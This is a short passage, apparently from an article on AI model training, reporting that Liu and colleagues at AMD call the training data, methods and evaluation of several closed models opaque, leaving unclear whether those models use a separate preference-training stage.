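
Much less is public about the leading closed models. Liu and colleagues at AMD describe the training data, methods and evaluation protocols of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark as opaque. If they are right, nothing public shows whether these models have a separate preference stage, where it comes in training, or how much of its gain remains in the finished model.
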